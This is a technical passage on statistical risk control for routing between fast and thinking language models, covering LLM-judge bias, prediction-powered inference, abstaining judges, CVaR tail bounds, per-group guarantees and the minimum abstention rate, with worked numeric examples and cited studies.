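Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J for judges of answers to MMLU-Pro questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.40 for one model's mathematics answers and 0.52 for another's. On biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.25 for Gemma. If J may be zero, no formula can recover the true rate from the judge's verdicts.

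The biology results also show why s and c measured on one model's answers may not apply to another's. Using one model's calibration for both models reversed the sign of the estimated difference in accuracy, and the confidence interval excluded the true difference. The same mistake can happen in a routing system if the operator checks the judge on the thinking model's answers and applies the correction to the fast model's answers. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with its interval, before relying on any corrected comparison.

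### Errors among the accepted answers

A correction estimated on all of one model's answers can still fail on the answers that reach users. The table gives a made-up example with 1,000 queries and a judge that never flags a good answer.

| Answers | Number | Bad | Bad answers the judge catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the system | 700 | 60 | 24 |
| Withheld | 300 | 140 | 136 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 160 |

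The judge catches 160 of the 200 bad answers overall, so s = 0.8. It flags 24 accepted answers, which gives a measured risk of 2.4%, and the correction raises this to 3.0%. The corrected risk would meet an operator's tolerance of 5%, but the true risk is 6.0%.

This pattern is plausible because the judge and the system may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training data. In that case, the system gives a wrong answer with high confidence and the judge marks it correct. The judge is then most accurate on answers that the system would withhold anyway.

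The operator could estimate s from the accepted answers only, which gives 24/60 = 0.4 and the correct risk of 6%. But each threshold accepts a different set of answers, and a strict threshold accepts few bad ones from which to estimate s. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a correction that allows a judge's error rates to vary between groups of outputs. Such a correction needs enough human grades in every group.

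### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference doesn't estimate s and c at all. People grade a random sample of n queries, the judge grades those and N others, and the estimated risk is

(average judge loss on the N queries) + (average of human loss minus judge loss on the n queries).

Suppose the judge in the table grades 10,000 queries and finds a risk of 2.4%. People grade 500 more and find 30 bad answers among those the system accepted, while the judge finds only 12. The second term is (30 − 12)/500 = 3.6%, and the total is the correct 6.0%. The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because any bias in the first term appears with the opposite sign in the second. A good judge makes the estimate more precise. Here the estimate is about as precise as one from 790 human grades alone.

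Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the share of bad answers in the human-graded sample differs from the share in the queries of interest. Their own correction stays valid as long as s and c are the same in both. For risk control, prediction-powered inference looks like the better choice, because an operator can meet its assumption by picking calibration queries at random for human grading, but can't make a judge err equally often on confident and hesitant answers, as the correction would require.

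Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, build the estimate into threshold selection. They put an upper confidence bound on the combined risk and choose the threshold by fixed-sequence testing. The bound has to allow for a wider range, since a single human grade can now contribute anything from −1 to 2. For binary losses they offer an alternative that keeps every term at 0 or 1:

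true risk ≤ measured risk + share of queries with a bad answer that the grader misses.

Each term on the right gets an exact binomial bound, and the two bounds share the failure probability. This version gives no credit for false alarms, so it is conservative when the grader raises many of them. (The bound for selective generation of code, described earlier, contains the same kind of allowance.)

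The tests used image classification and movie reviews rather than open-ended text. On ImageNet, at least 85% of prediction sets had to contain the true label, with an allowed failure probability of 0.1. A classifier with 81% accuracy supplied the machine labels, and treating them as true broke the guarantee. Both finite-sample methods kept it, and the binary version did better when there were few human labels. A version based on the normal approximation missed the target in 18% of splits when it had 130 human labels.

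### How many human labels a correction needs

Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the true risk is 0.04. To certify the system about half the time, the operator needs a 95% margin of about 0.01 above the estimate. With human grades alone, the normal approximation gives n = (1.645/0.01)² × 0.04 × 0.96, or about 1,040 labels. The table gives the number of human labels needed with each of three hypothetical judges, assuming that the judge can grade unlimited further queries and has a fixed error rate on bad answers and a fixed error rate on good ones.

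| Judge | s | c | Labels for the correction formula | Labels for prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.6 | 1 | 720 | 430 |
| Accurate | 0.9 | 0.98 | 780 | 620 |
| Oversensitive | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5,100 | 2,600 |

The lenient judge saves more labels than the accurate one, although it misses four times as many bad answers. Good answers outnumber bad ones by 24 to 1, so when the accurate judge rejects 2% of good answers, it raises false alarms on 1.9% of all queries, while the lenient judge's misses affect 1.6%. The oversensitive judge is worse than no judge. Giving the judge's grades less weight would limit the damage, but for a finite-sample guarantee the operator has to choose the weight using separate data.

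These figures are optimistic. A sample of 430 would contain about 17 bad answers, and the lenient judge would miss 7 of them. The normal approximation is unreliable with so few bad answers. With exact binomial bounds, the requirement rises to roughly 700 labels with the lenient judge and 1,300 with human grades alone. Raising the chance of passing from one half to four in five takes more than twice as many labels. A system whose true risk is further below the limit needs far fewer. At a true risk of 0.03, for example, about 200 human labels give an even chance of passing under the normal approximation.

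Lee and colleagues also compared the correction formula with human grades alone. Their condition for when a judge is worth using implies that, if 5% of answers are bad, a judge equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right about 96% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was good enough to beat human votes alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark. Risk control needs losses only on the calibration queries, so an operator who can collect 1,000 human grades may do better without the judge.

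### Judges that abstain

Another remedy is to use only those verdicts that people would probably share. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), a judge compares two answers and gives a verdict only if its confidence reaches a threshold. Fixed-sequence testing with exact binomial bounds sets the threshold, so that with probability at least 1 − α,

P(the judge agrees with people | the judge gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − ε.

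The confidence comes from simulated annotators. The model is given a few of one person's preferences and predicts which answer that person would choose, then does the same for several other people. If the average probability strongly favours one answer, confidence is high. With GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, the average gap between confidence and actual agreement was 0.10, compared with 0.22 for the probability the model gave its own verdict. To save money, the system tries Mistral-7B first, then GPT-3.5-turbo, and uses GPT-4-turbo only if neither is confident enough.

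Jung and colleagues calibrated the system on 500 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85% agreement and α = 0.1. The system gave verdicts on 63% of comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits. Choosing GPT-4-turbo's threshold from the observed agreement, without a confidence bound, met the target in only 54% of splits. The system also remained reliable when the calibration comparisons involved different models from the test comparisons.

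An agreement rate of 85% is still far too low for a tolerance of 0.05. If the fast model loses 5% of comparisons according to the judge, and people would reverse up to 15% of the verdicts, the true share of defeats could be as high as 20%. The remaining 37% of comparisons also need a loss. Leaving them out would limit the guarantee to queries that are easy to judge, and giving each a loss of 1 would make the tolerance impossible to meet. The operator can send them to human graders, who would grade about 370 comparisons per 1,000 calibration queries.

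### Human loss, machine score

The operator can avoid the problem of judge errors altogether by using the judge for the score and people for the loss. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, do this for toxic replies. For each calibration prompt, a language model writes a set of candidate replies, people rate how toxic each one is, and a machine scores them too. The loss at a given cut-off is the worst human rating among the replies whose machine score falls below it. Calibration picks the highest cut-off that keeps an upper bound on the risk within the tolerance. (The risk in their experiments is a tail measure, such as the average over the worst tenth of prompts.)

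After deployment, the system samples replies until one scores below the cut-off. The guarantee applies to human ratings, and it holds in large samples however poorly the machine's scores match them. However, a poor match means the system has to sample more replies. In experiments on 10,000 prompts, the risk stayed within the limit when the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.57, 0.68 or 0.78, and the system needed fewer replies as the correlation rose.

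The "human" ratings in those experiments, however, came from a toxicity classifier called Detoxify rather than from people, and the machine scores came from a version of Detoxify retrained on biased data. The procedure used 6,000 prompts for calibration with up to 32 replies each, so a study of that size with human raters could need nearly 200,000 ratings. A system that either gives one answer or abstains would need only 6,000.

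### When people disagree

All these remedies treat human grades as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that graders agree or that some rule settles their disagreements, and Feng and colleagues leave subjective tasks to future work. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out that researchers who evaluate generated text don't agree on what human judgment is or how to collect it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* notes that LLM judges trained on human verdicts inherit the inconsistencies in them, so these judges can't settle the matter either.

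Jung and colleagues measured the disagreement by collecting three to five votes on each of a sample of Chatbot Arena comparisons. On average, the more popular answer received 90% of the votes on comparisons that their system judged and 82% on those where it abstained. Random voting would produce averages of 75% with three voters and 69% with five, so people agreed only somewhat more than chance on the comparisons where the system abstained.

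The effect of grading errors depends on how the true loss is defined. Suppose it is the verdict a large panel would reach, and each grader departs from the panel at random 10% of the time. With one grader per answer, a true risk of 4% produces an observed risk of about 13%. A majority vote of five independent graders lowers the observed risk to 4.8%, just within a tolerance of 5%, but requires five times as many grades. If each grader departs from the panel 20% of the time, the majority vote of five still gives an observed risk of about 9%.

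The true loss could instead be the verdict of a randomly chosen user. Disagreement is then part of the risk rather than an error in measuring it, and one grade per answer is enough as long as the graders resemble the users. Chen and colleagues define human ratings this way, as random even for a fixed reply. This definition suits the request for a lighthouse story because no panel has the authority to overrule a reader's opinion of a story.

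It can also force a system with a strict tolerance to use the thinking model for most requests. If the fast and thinking models write equally good stories and readers have to pick one, the fast model's story loses half the time. Its average defeat loss is 0.5, so at ε = 0.05 the system could use the fast model for at most a tenth of such requests.

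## What a bound on average semantic loss promises

Suppose an operator calibrates a routing system on open-ended prompts and announces that its average semantic loss is at most 0.08, with 95% confidence. The loss is the embedding distance between the answer a user receives and the thinking model's answer, as in the Arena-Hard experiment in *PAC Reasoning*. Even if this distance tracked quality perfectly, a customer could easily think the bound guarantees more than it does.

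### A distance is not an error rate

Unlike a tolerance on right-or-wrong loss, a tolerance of 0.08 on embedding loss doesn't correspond to a particular number of errors. The average loss is 0.08 if every answer has a cosine similarity of 0.92 to its reference, but also if 92 answers in a hundred copy the reference and the other eight have a similarity of 0.

Huang and colleagues report both kinds of loss as "Error (%)". One system's error on MATH-500 is 3.08, which means that on about 3% of problems the system was wrong and the thinking model was right. Its error on Arena-Hard is 8.84, which is an average embedding loss of 0.0884 multiplied by 100. This is not a count of bad answers, though a reader who has just seen the mathematics results will probably take it to mean nine bad answers in a hundred.

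To bound a percentage of answers instead of an average loss, an operator can choose a cut-off, say 0.2, and assign a loss of 1 to any answer whose embedding loss is at least that high and 0 to the rest. The exact binomial bound then applies, and the certified number is an upper limit on how often answers are that far from the reference. That frequency still isn't the share of bad answers, since a good answer can be far from the reference.

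### All queries or only the fast answers

Escalated queries count as zero loss, so the average loss among the fast model's answers is the overall average divided by the share of queries it answers. An overall limit of 0.08 allows an average loss of 0.10 among those answers if the system escalates 20% of queries, and 0.20 if it escalates 60%.

A system that escalates many problems can meet a strict tolerance on average loss even when the average loss on its fast answers exceeds that tolerance. In one MATH-500 setting in *PAC Reasoning*, with ε = 0.01, the system escalated 63.3% of the problems and the mean loss over all problems was 0.009. Among the problems left to the fast model, the mean loss was 0.009/0.367, or about 0.025.

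Kotte calls the average loss over all queries the effective risk and the average loss over only the answers given the emitted risk. Whether a system passes can depend on which measure is used. In tests that carried thresholds from one dataset to another, Kotte also tried adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold after each graded answer. With a limit of 0.10, its emitted risk exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 runs and its effective risk in 11. The five runs that kept effective risk within the limit abstained on 75% to 100% of queries.

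The operator can limit the loss among fast answers directly by computing the upper confidence bound from only the calibration queries that the fast model would answer, as Kotte does. This makes the margin wider because it uses fewer queries. For instance, if 20% of 450 calibration queries are escalated, 360 remain.

### The worst answers

An average also says little about the worst answers. Markov's inequality gives the most that an average can rule out. If a share q of answers have a loss of at least t, those answers alone contribute at least qt to the average, so

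q ≤ average loss / t.

An average loss of 0.08 allows up to 40% of answers to have a loss of 0.2 or more, or up to 16% to have a loss of 0.5 or more. If the system escalates 20% of queries, the 40% must all come from the 80% that get fast answers, so up to half of the fast answers could be 0.2 or more away from the reference.

Markov's inequality describes the worst case, and real losses are probably more evenly spread. The standard deviations in *PAC Reasoning* can't confirm this, because they measure how much the mean varied between runs rather than the spread of losses across answers. An operator who has the calibration losses can plot them to check.

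Finance has standard measures for this problem. The value at risk at level β, or VaR, is a quantile: the smallest loss that at least a share β of cases don't exceed. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages the quantiles above that level:

CVaR(β) = (1/(1 − β)) ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from β to 1.

At β = 0.9, CVaR is the average loss over the worst tenth of queries. The table shows four made-up systems with the same mean loss.

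| Losses | Mean | VaR(0.9) | CVaR(0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 on every query | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 on 40% of queries, 0 on the rest | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 on 16% of queries, 0 on the rest | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 on 8% of queries, 0 on the rest | 0.08 | 0 | 0.8 |

The last system gives a terrible answer to one query in twelve, yet its VaR is 0 because more than 90% of its answers have no loss. Chen and colleagues prefer CVaR for this reason. A limit of 0.2 on CVaR(0.9) would allow at most 4% of answers to have a loss of 0.5 or more, compared with 16% under the limit of 0.08 on the mean.

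Tail measures need more data, since the worst tenth of 300 calibration queries is only 30 queries. Chen and colleagues compare three upper bounds on CVaR. One uses a normal approximation and is valid only in large samples. The other two hold at any sample size but are loose because they bound all the quantiles at once. The simpler of these two uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality and assigns the maximum possible loss to the top √(ln(2/α)/(2n)) of the distribution. With n = 300 and α = 0.05, that is the top 7.8%. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound on CVaR(0.9) is then at least 0.78, even if every calibration loss is 0. Lowering this minimum to 0.05 would take about 74,000 calibration queries.

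In the toxicity experiments, all three bounds were calibrated on 6,000 prompts and kept CVaR within limits ranging from 0.15 to 0.35. The normal approximation came closest to the limit, so it needed the fewest sampled replies. Its advantage grew as the tail narrowed.

Two other approaches give weaker guarantees about the tail. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends conformal risk control to CVaR, but its guarantee still requires exchangeable data and a monotone loss. Pang and colleagues filter out atypical answers and use CVaR to define the filter's goal, which is that the worst of the removed answers must be worse, by a set amount, than the worst of those that remain. This checks that the filter removes the right answers, but it doesn't limit how bad the remaining ones can be.

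### Groups of queries

The average can also hide a group of users who get much worse answers than everyone else. By most accounts, creative writing makes up a third of the prompts in Arena-Hard 2.0. If the average loss were 0.24 on those prompts and 0 on the others, the overall average would still be 0.08.

A guarantee for each query would solve this, but Huang and colleagues cite a proof that such a guarantee would force the system to use the thinking model for almost every query. They propose guarantees for groups instead. Their method for known groups, G-PAC, splits the calibration set by a label such as subject or difficulty and runs the procedure from *PAC Reasoning* separately on each part. Each group gets its own threshold, and its risk is at most ε with probability at least 1 − α.

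G-PAC made a large difference on ZebraLogic, where the groups are puzzle sizes and the loss is 0 or 1. With a tolerance of ε = 0.08 and an uncertainty score based on token probabilities, a single threshold gave an average loss of 0.060, but the loss on the largest puzzles exceeded the tolerance, and the excess over all groups totalled 0.103. G-PAC removed the excess but reduced the token savings from 28% to 11%.

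If the queries have no labels, the second method, C-PAC, groups them by clustering their uncertainty scores. Clustering on one part of the calibration data and choosing the thresholds on another preserves the guarantee for each cluster. If both steps use the same data, the limit becomes ε plus a term that depends on how far the clusters differ from the best possible grouping.

Huang and colleagues tested C-PAC on Arena-Hard with three clusters and embedding loss. The tolerance ε was 0.1 for the Qwen models and 0.15 for the Llama-based ones. The table shows the results when separate data was used for clustering, given as losses rather than percentages. Group excess is the total amount by which groups exceeded ε under a single threshold. Under C-PAC, the excess was 0 in every row.

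| Models | Uncertainty score | Mean loss, one threshold | Group excess, one threshold | Mean loss, C-PAC | Tokens saved, one threshold | Tokens saved, C-PAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Token probabilities | 0.088 | 0 | 0.085 | 52% | 47% |
| Qwen | Model's own estimate | 0.086 | 0.037 | 0.053 | 30% | 11% |
| Qwen | Trained router | 0.089 | 0.044 | 0.088 | 33% | 42% |
| Llama | Token probabilities | 0.135 | 0.039 | 0.131 | 43% | 37% |
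| Llama | Model's own estimate | 0.133 | 0.064 | 0.126 | 29% | 23% |
| Llama | Trained router | 0.132 | 0.087 | 0.132 | 13% | 36% |

Using the same data for both steps gave similar results. In the first row, a single threshold already kept every group within the tolerance, so C-PAC gave up some savings without reducing the excess. In the other five rows, C-PAC removed a violation.

The violations occur because the clusters are ranges of the uncertainty score. A single threshold sends the most uncertain range to the thinking model, where the loss is 0, and keeps most of the fast answers in the lower ranges. These zeros bring the overall average loss under ε even though the average in one of the lower ranges exceeds ε.

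With the trained router, C-PAC removed the violations and saved more tokens. The router is a classifier that takes only the prompt as input and was trained on benchmarks with answer keys, so it may rank open-ended prompts poorly. Separate thresholds can compensate by letting the fast model answer prompts in a range that the router rated as uncertain but where the loss is low.

Grouping doesn't always save tokens, though. Suppose two groups are the same size, and the fast model's loss is always 0.15 in one and 0 in the other. With ε = 0.08, a single threshold lets the fast model answer everything, because the average loss is 0.075. If each group has to meet the limit separately, the system must escalate nearly half of the first group.

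The zeros for C-PAC are weaker evidence than they appear. The metric averages each group's loss over 100 trials before comparing it with ε. A group with a loss of 0.07 in half of the trials and 0.12 in the other half would average 0.095 and show no excess at ε = 0.1, even though it exceeded ε half the time. The guarantee allows a loss above ε in only 5% of calibrations. Huang and colleagues say a zero means that no group exceeded ε in any trial, but that doesn't follow from their formula.

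The 95% confidence also applies to each group separately. With three groups and independent calibration data, the chance that all three limits hold could be as low as 0.95³, or 86%. An operator who wants 95% for all three together can divide α by three, but this widens the margins. Splitting the data widens them too, because 450 calibration queries divided evenly among three groups leave 150 in each, which multiplies the normal margin by about 1.7.

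C-PAC clusters prompts by uncertainty score, and users wouldn't recognise these clusters as groups. It can limit the loss on prompts with middling uncertainty while answers to story requests or beginners' prompts are still poor. Huang and colleagues chose clustering because Arena-Hard has no predefined group labels, but version 2.0 separates creative writing from the other prompts, so an operator could apply G-PAC to the two parts.

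### What the 95% refers to

The 95% is the share of calibration set draws for which the risk stays within the limit, not a share of the answers. In the other 5% of draws, the risk may exceed the limit by any amount.

The figure is only approximate if the bound relies on a normal approximation, as in the main experiments of *PAC Reasoning*. The paper tests this with simulated queries whose true risk is known. Each query has an uncertainty score s, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the fast answer is wrong with probability 0.01 + 0.2s². The tolerance is 0.04. In a sparse version, the error probability and the tolerance are both a quarter as large. The table shows how often the chosen threshold was too risky in 1,000 simulated calibrations. The intended rate was 5%.

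| Calibration queries | Tolerance | Normal approximation | Exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.04 | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| 500 | 0.01 (sparse) | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| 2,000 | 0.04 | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| 2,000 | 0.01 (sparse) | 5.8% | 3.4% |

The 11.7% is easy to reproduce by hand. At a true risk of 0.01, a sample of 500 contains five errors on average. The normal approximation accepts a threshold if the sample contains at most two errors, which happens by luck about 12% of the time. The exact bound accepts at most one, which happens 4% of the time. A sample with few errors also has a small estimated variance, so the normal approximation gives lucky samples a margin that is too narrow.

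The approximation should work better for embedding losses, which are usually small positive numbers, than for losses that are mostly zeros with a few ones. It can still fail if the sample misses a few answers that are very far from the reference, which are the ones an operator should worry about most.

The main experiments also have a problem that the simulation avoids. Their margin ignores the random variation in which queries are in the calibration set. With the paper's settings, when losses are right-or-wrong and errors are rare, this adds about as much variance as the random choice of which thinking answers to collect. The margin should then be √2 times as wide, and without that correction a nominal failure rate of 5% becomes about 12%. The shortfall is smaller for embedding losses if most fast answers have similar losses.

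The paper also counts how many of 100 runs kept the loss on the test queries within ε. With the Qwen models and token probabilities, 89 runs did so on MATH-500 and 85 on ZebraLogic. Part of the shortfall from 95 is due to chance variation in the test queries, so these counts don't measure the failure rate directly. The margin clearly helped, since choosing the threshold from the average calibration loss alone kept the test loss within ε in only 36 runs on MATH-500 and none on ZebraLogic.

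Bounds that hold at any sample size avoid these problems but are conservative. Hoeffding's bound covers embedding losses, unlike the exact binomial bound. It produced no violations in the simulation, but with 500 queries it sent every query to the thinking model.

It would do the same on Arena-Hard. The version of Hoeffding's bound in *PAC Reasoning* must allow for the doubled losses that come with the coin flips. With 900 draws and an embedding loss clipped at 1, its margin is 0.09, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.08 even before the operator adds any observed loss. Collecting all 450 thinking answers and dropping the coin flips would cut the margin to 0.058. To stay within the tolerance, the average calibration loss could then be at most 0.022, so the system would still escalate most prompts.

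### Choosing the tolerance

*PAC Reasoning* recommends setting ε to the application's acceptable loss relative to the thinking model. This is sensible for errors on mathematics problems, but few people know how much cosine distance they can accept, so comparisons with known quantities help.

If ε is above the average loss when the fast model answers every query, the fast model alone already meets the limit, so the guarantee adds nothing. Some published tolerances are close to that average loss. On MATH-500, Huang and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.42 for the Llama-based pair. The fast model solves 45.2% of the problems and the thinking model 85.8%, so always using the fast model has a loss of at least 0.406. The tolerance therefore allows the system to lose almost all of the thinking model's advantage, or possibly all of it.

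The Qwen pair has a similar problem at ε = 0.05. In *PAC Reasoning*, a router that sent only 2% of MATH-500 problems to the thinking model had a loss of 0.0435. The fast model alone would therefore have a loss between 0.0435 and about 0.063, probably near the lower end. At this tolerance, the calibrated system escalated 8.8% of problems, presumably mostly to provide the statistical margin.

On Arena-Hard, with ε = 0.1 and token probabilities, the Qwen system saved 52% of tokens. If a fast answer takes about 40% as many tokens as a thinking answer, the most it could have saved is 60%, so it escalated only about 8% of prompts. An operator should report ε next to the loss of the fast model alone, so readers can see how strict the limit is. The resampling baseline, the distance between two answers from the thinking model, is a useful comparison at the lower end.

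Human ratings can show how much a given embedding loss matters to users. The operator could take a few hundred pairs of fast and thinking answers from outside the calibration set, sort them by embedding loss, and ask people whether they would mind getting the fast answer. If hardly anyone minds below 0.05 and most people mind above 0.2, the operator can choose a cut-off between them and limit how often answers exceed it. If the ratings don't depend on the embedding loss, no value of ε is meaningful and the operator needs a different loss.

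The scale needs this kind of check because, as Chen and colleagues explain, a reply with a machine toxicity score of 0.85 may be very offensive at work but acceptable in a historical study. To choose their own limits, they remove the replies with the worst ratings and compute the CVaR of the rest. It was about 0.81 after removing 1% of replies, 0.36 after 10% and 0.14 after 20%, which led them to limits between 0.15 and 0.35. An operator can use the same method to set ε at the level the system would reach if people removed a given share of its worst answers.

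To make individual scores easier to interpret, Chen and colleagues also suggest giving each answer the smallest tolerance at which the system would accept it, although they leave the theory to future work. A support team could read a value of 0.03 or 0.15 more easily than a raw uncertainty score. But that value describes a policy of accepting such answers, not the expected loss of any single answer.

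### The feasibility floor

As mentioned earlier, a system whose error rate exceeds the limit on the answers it gives must withhold at least a certain share of them. Kotte derives this minimum for any bounded loss. Let μ be the base risk, meaning the average loss if the system answered every query, and M the largest possible loss. Suppose the system answers a share p of queries. If it meets the limit, those queries contribute at most εp to μ. The withheld queries contribute at most M each, or M(1 − p) in total. So

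μ ≤ εp + M(1 − p),

and solving for the share of withheld queries gives

1 − p ≥ (μ − ε)/(M − ε).

For example, Kotte's largest model had a base risk of 0.24 when extracting names from news text. With ε = 0.10 and M = 1, it must abstain on at least 0.14/0.90 = 15.6% of inputs. The smallest model, with a base risk of 0.42, must abstain on at least 35.6%. Kotte checked 159 combinations of model, dataset and target where the base risk exceeded the limit, and even a selector given every loss in advance never abstained on a smaller share of inputs than the calculated minimum.

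The largest possible loss, M, matters more for embeddings than for right-or-wrong marking. Suppose a fast model has an average embedding loss of 0.12 and the operator wants an average of 0.08 among the answers it gives. With M = 1, the model must withhold at least 0.04/0.92, or 4.3%, of its answers. If no answer can have a loss above 0.4, this minimum rises to 0.04/0.32, or 12.5%, because withholding an answer can't remove more than 0.4 from the total loss. The largest loss in a sample may understate M, so an operator who isn't sure of M should use 1, which gives a lower but still valid minimum.

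The same argument works for a routing system whose average loss covers all queries. The fast answers may then contribute ε in total rather than εp, so the system must escalate at least (μ − ε)/M of its queries. In the example, this minimum is 10% with M = 0.4 and 4% with M = 1.

A real system will usually withhold more than the floor, because it reaches the floor only if every withheld answer has the largest possible loss. That requires enough such answers and a score that separates them from the rest. If the score is unrelated to the loss, withholding answers doesn't change the average loss of those that remain, so a system whose average loss μ is above the limit ε can meet the limit only by abstaining on everything. The operator can estimate μ from a few hundred graded answers before calibration. If the floor is too high, a larger calibration set won't lower it, but a better model or a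 larger ε can.
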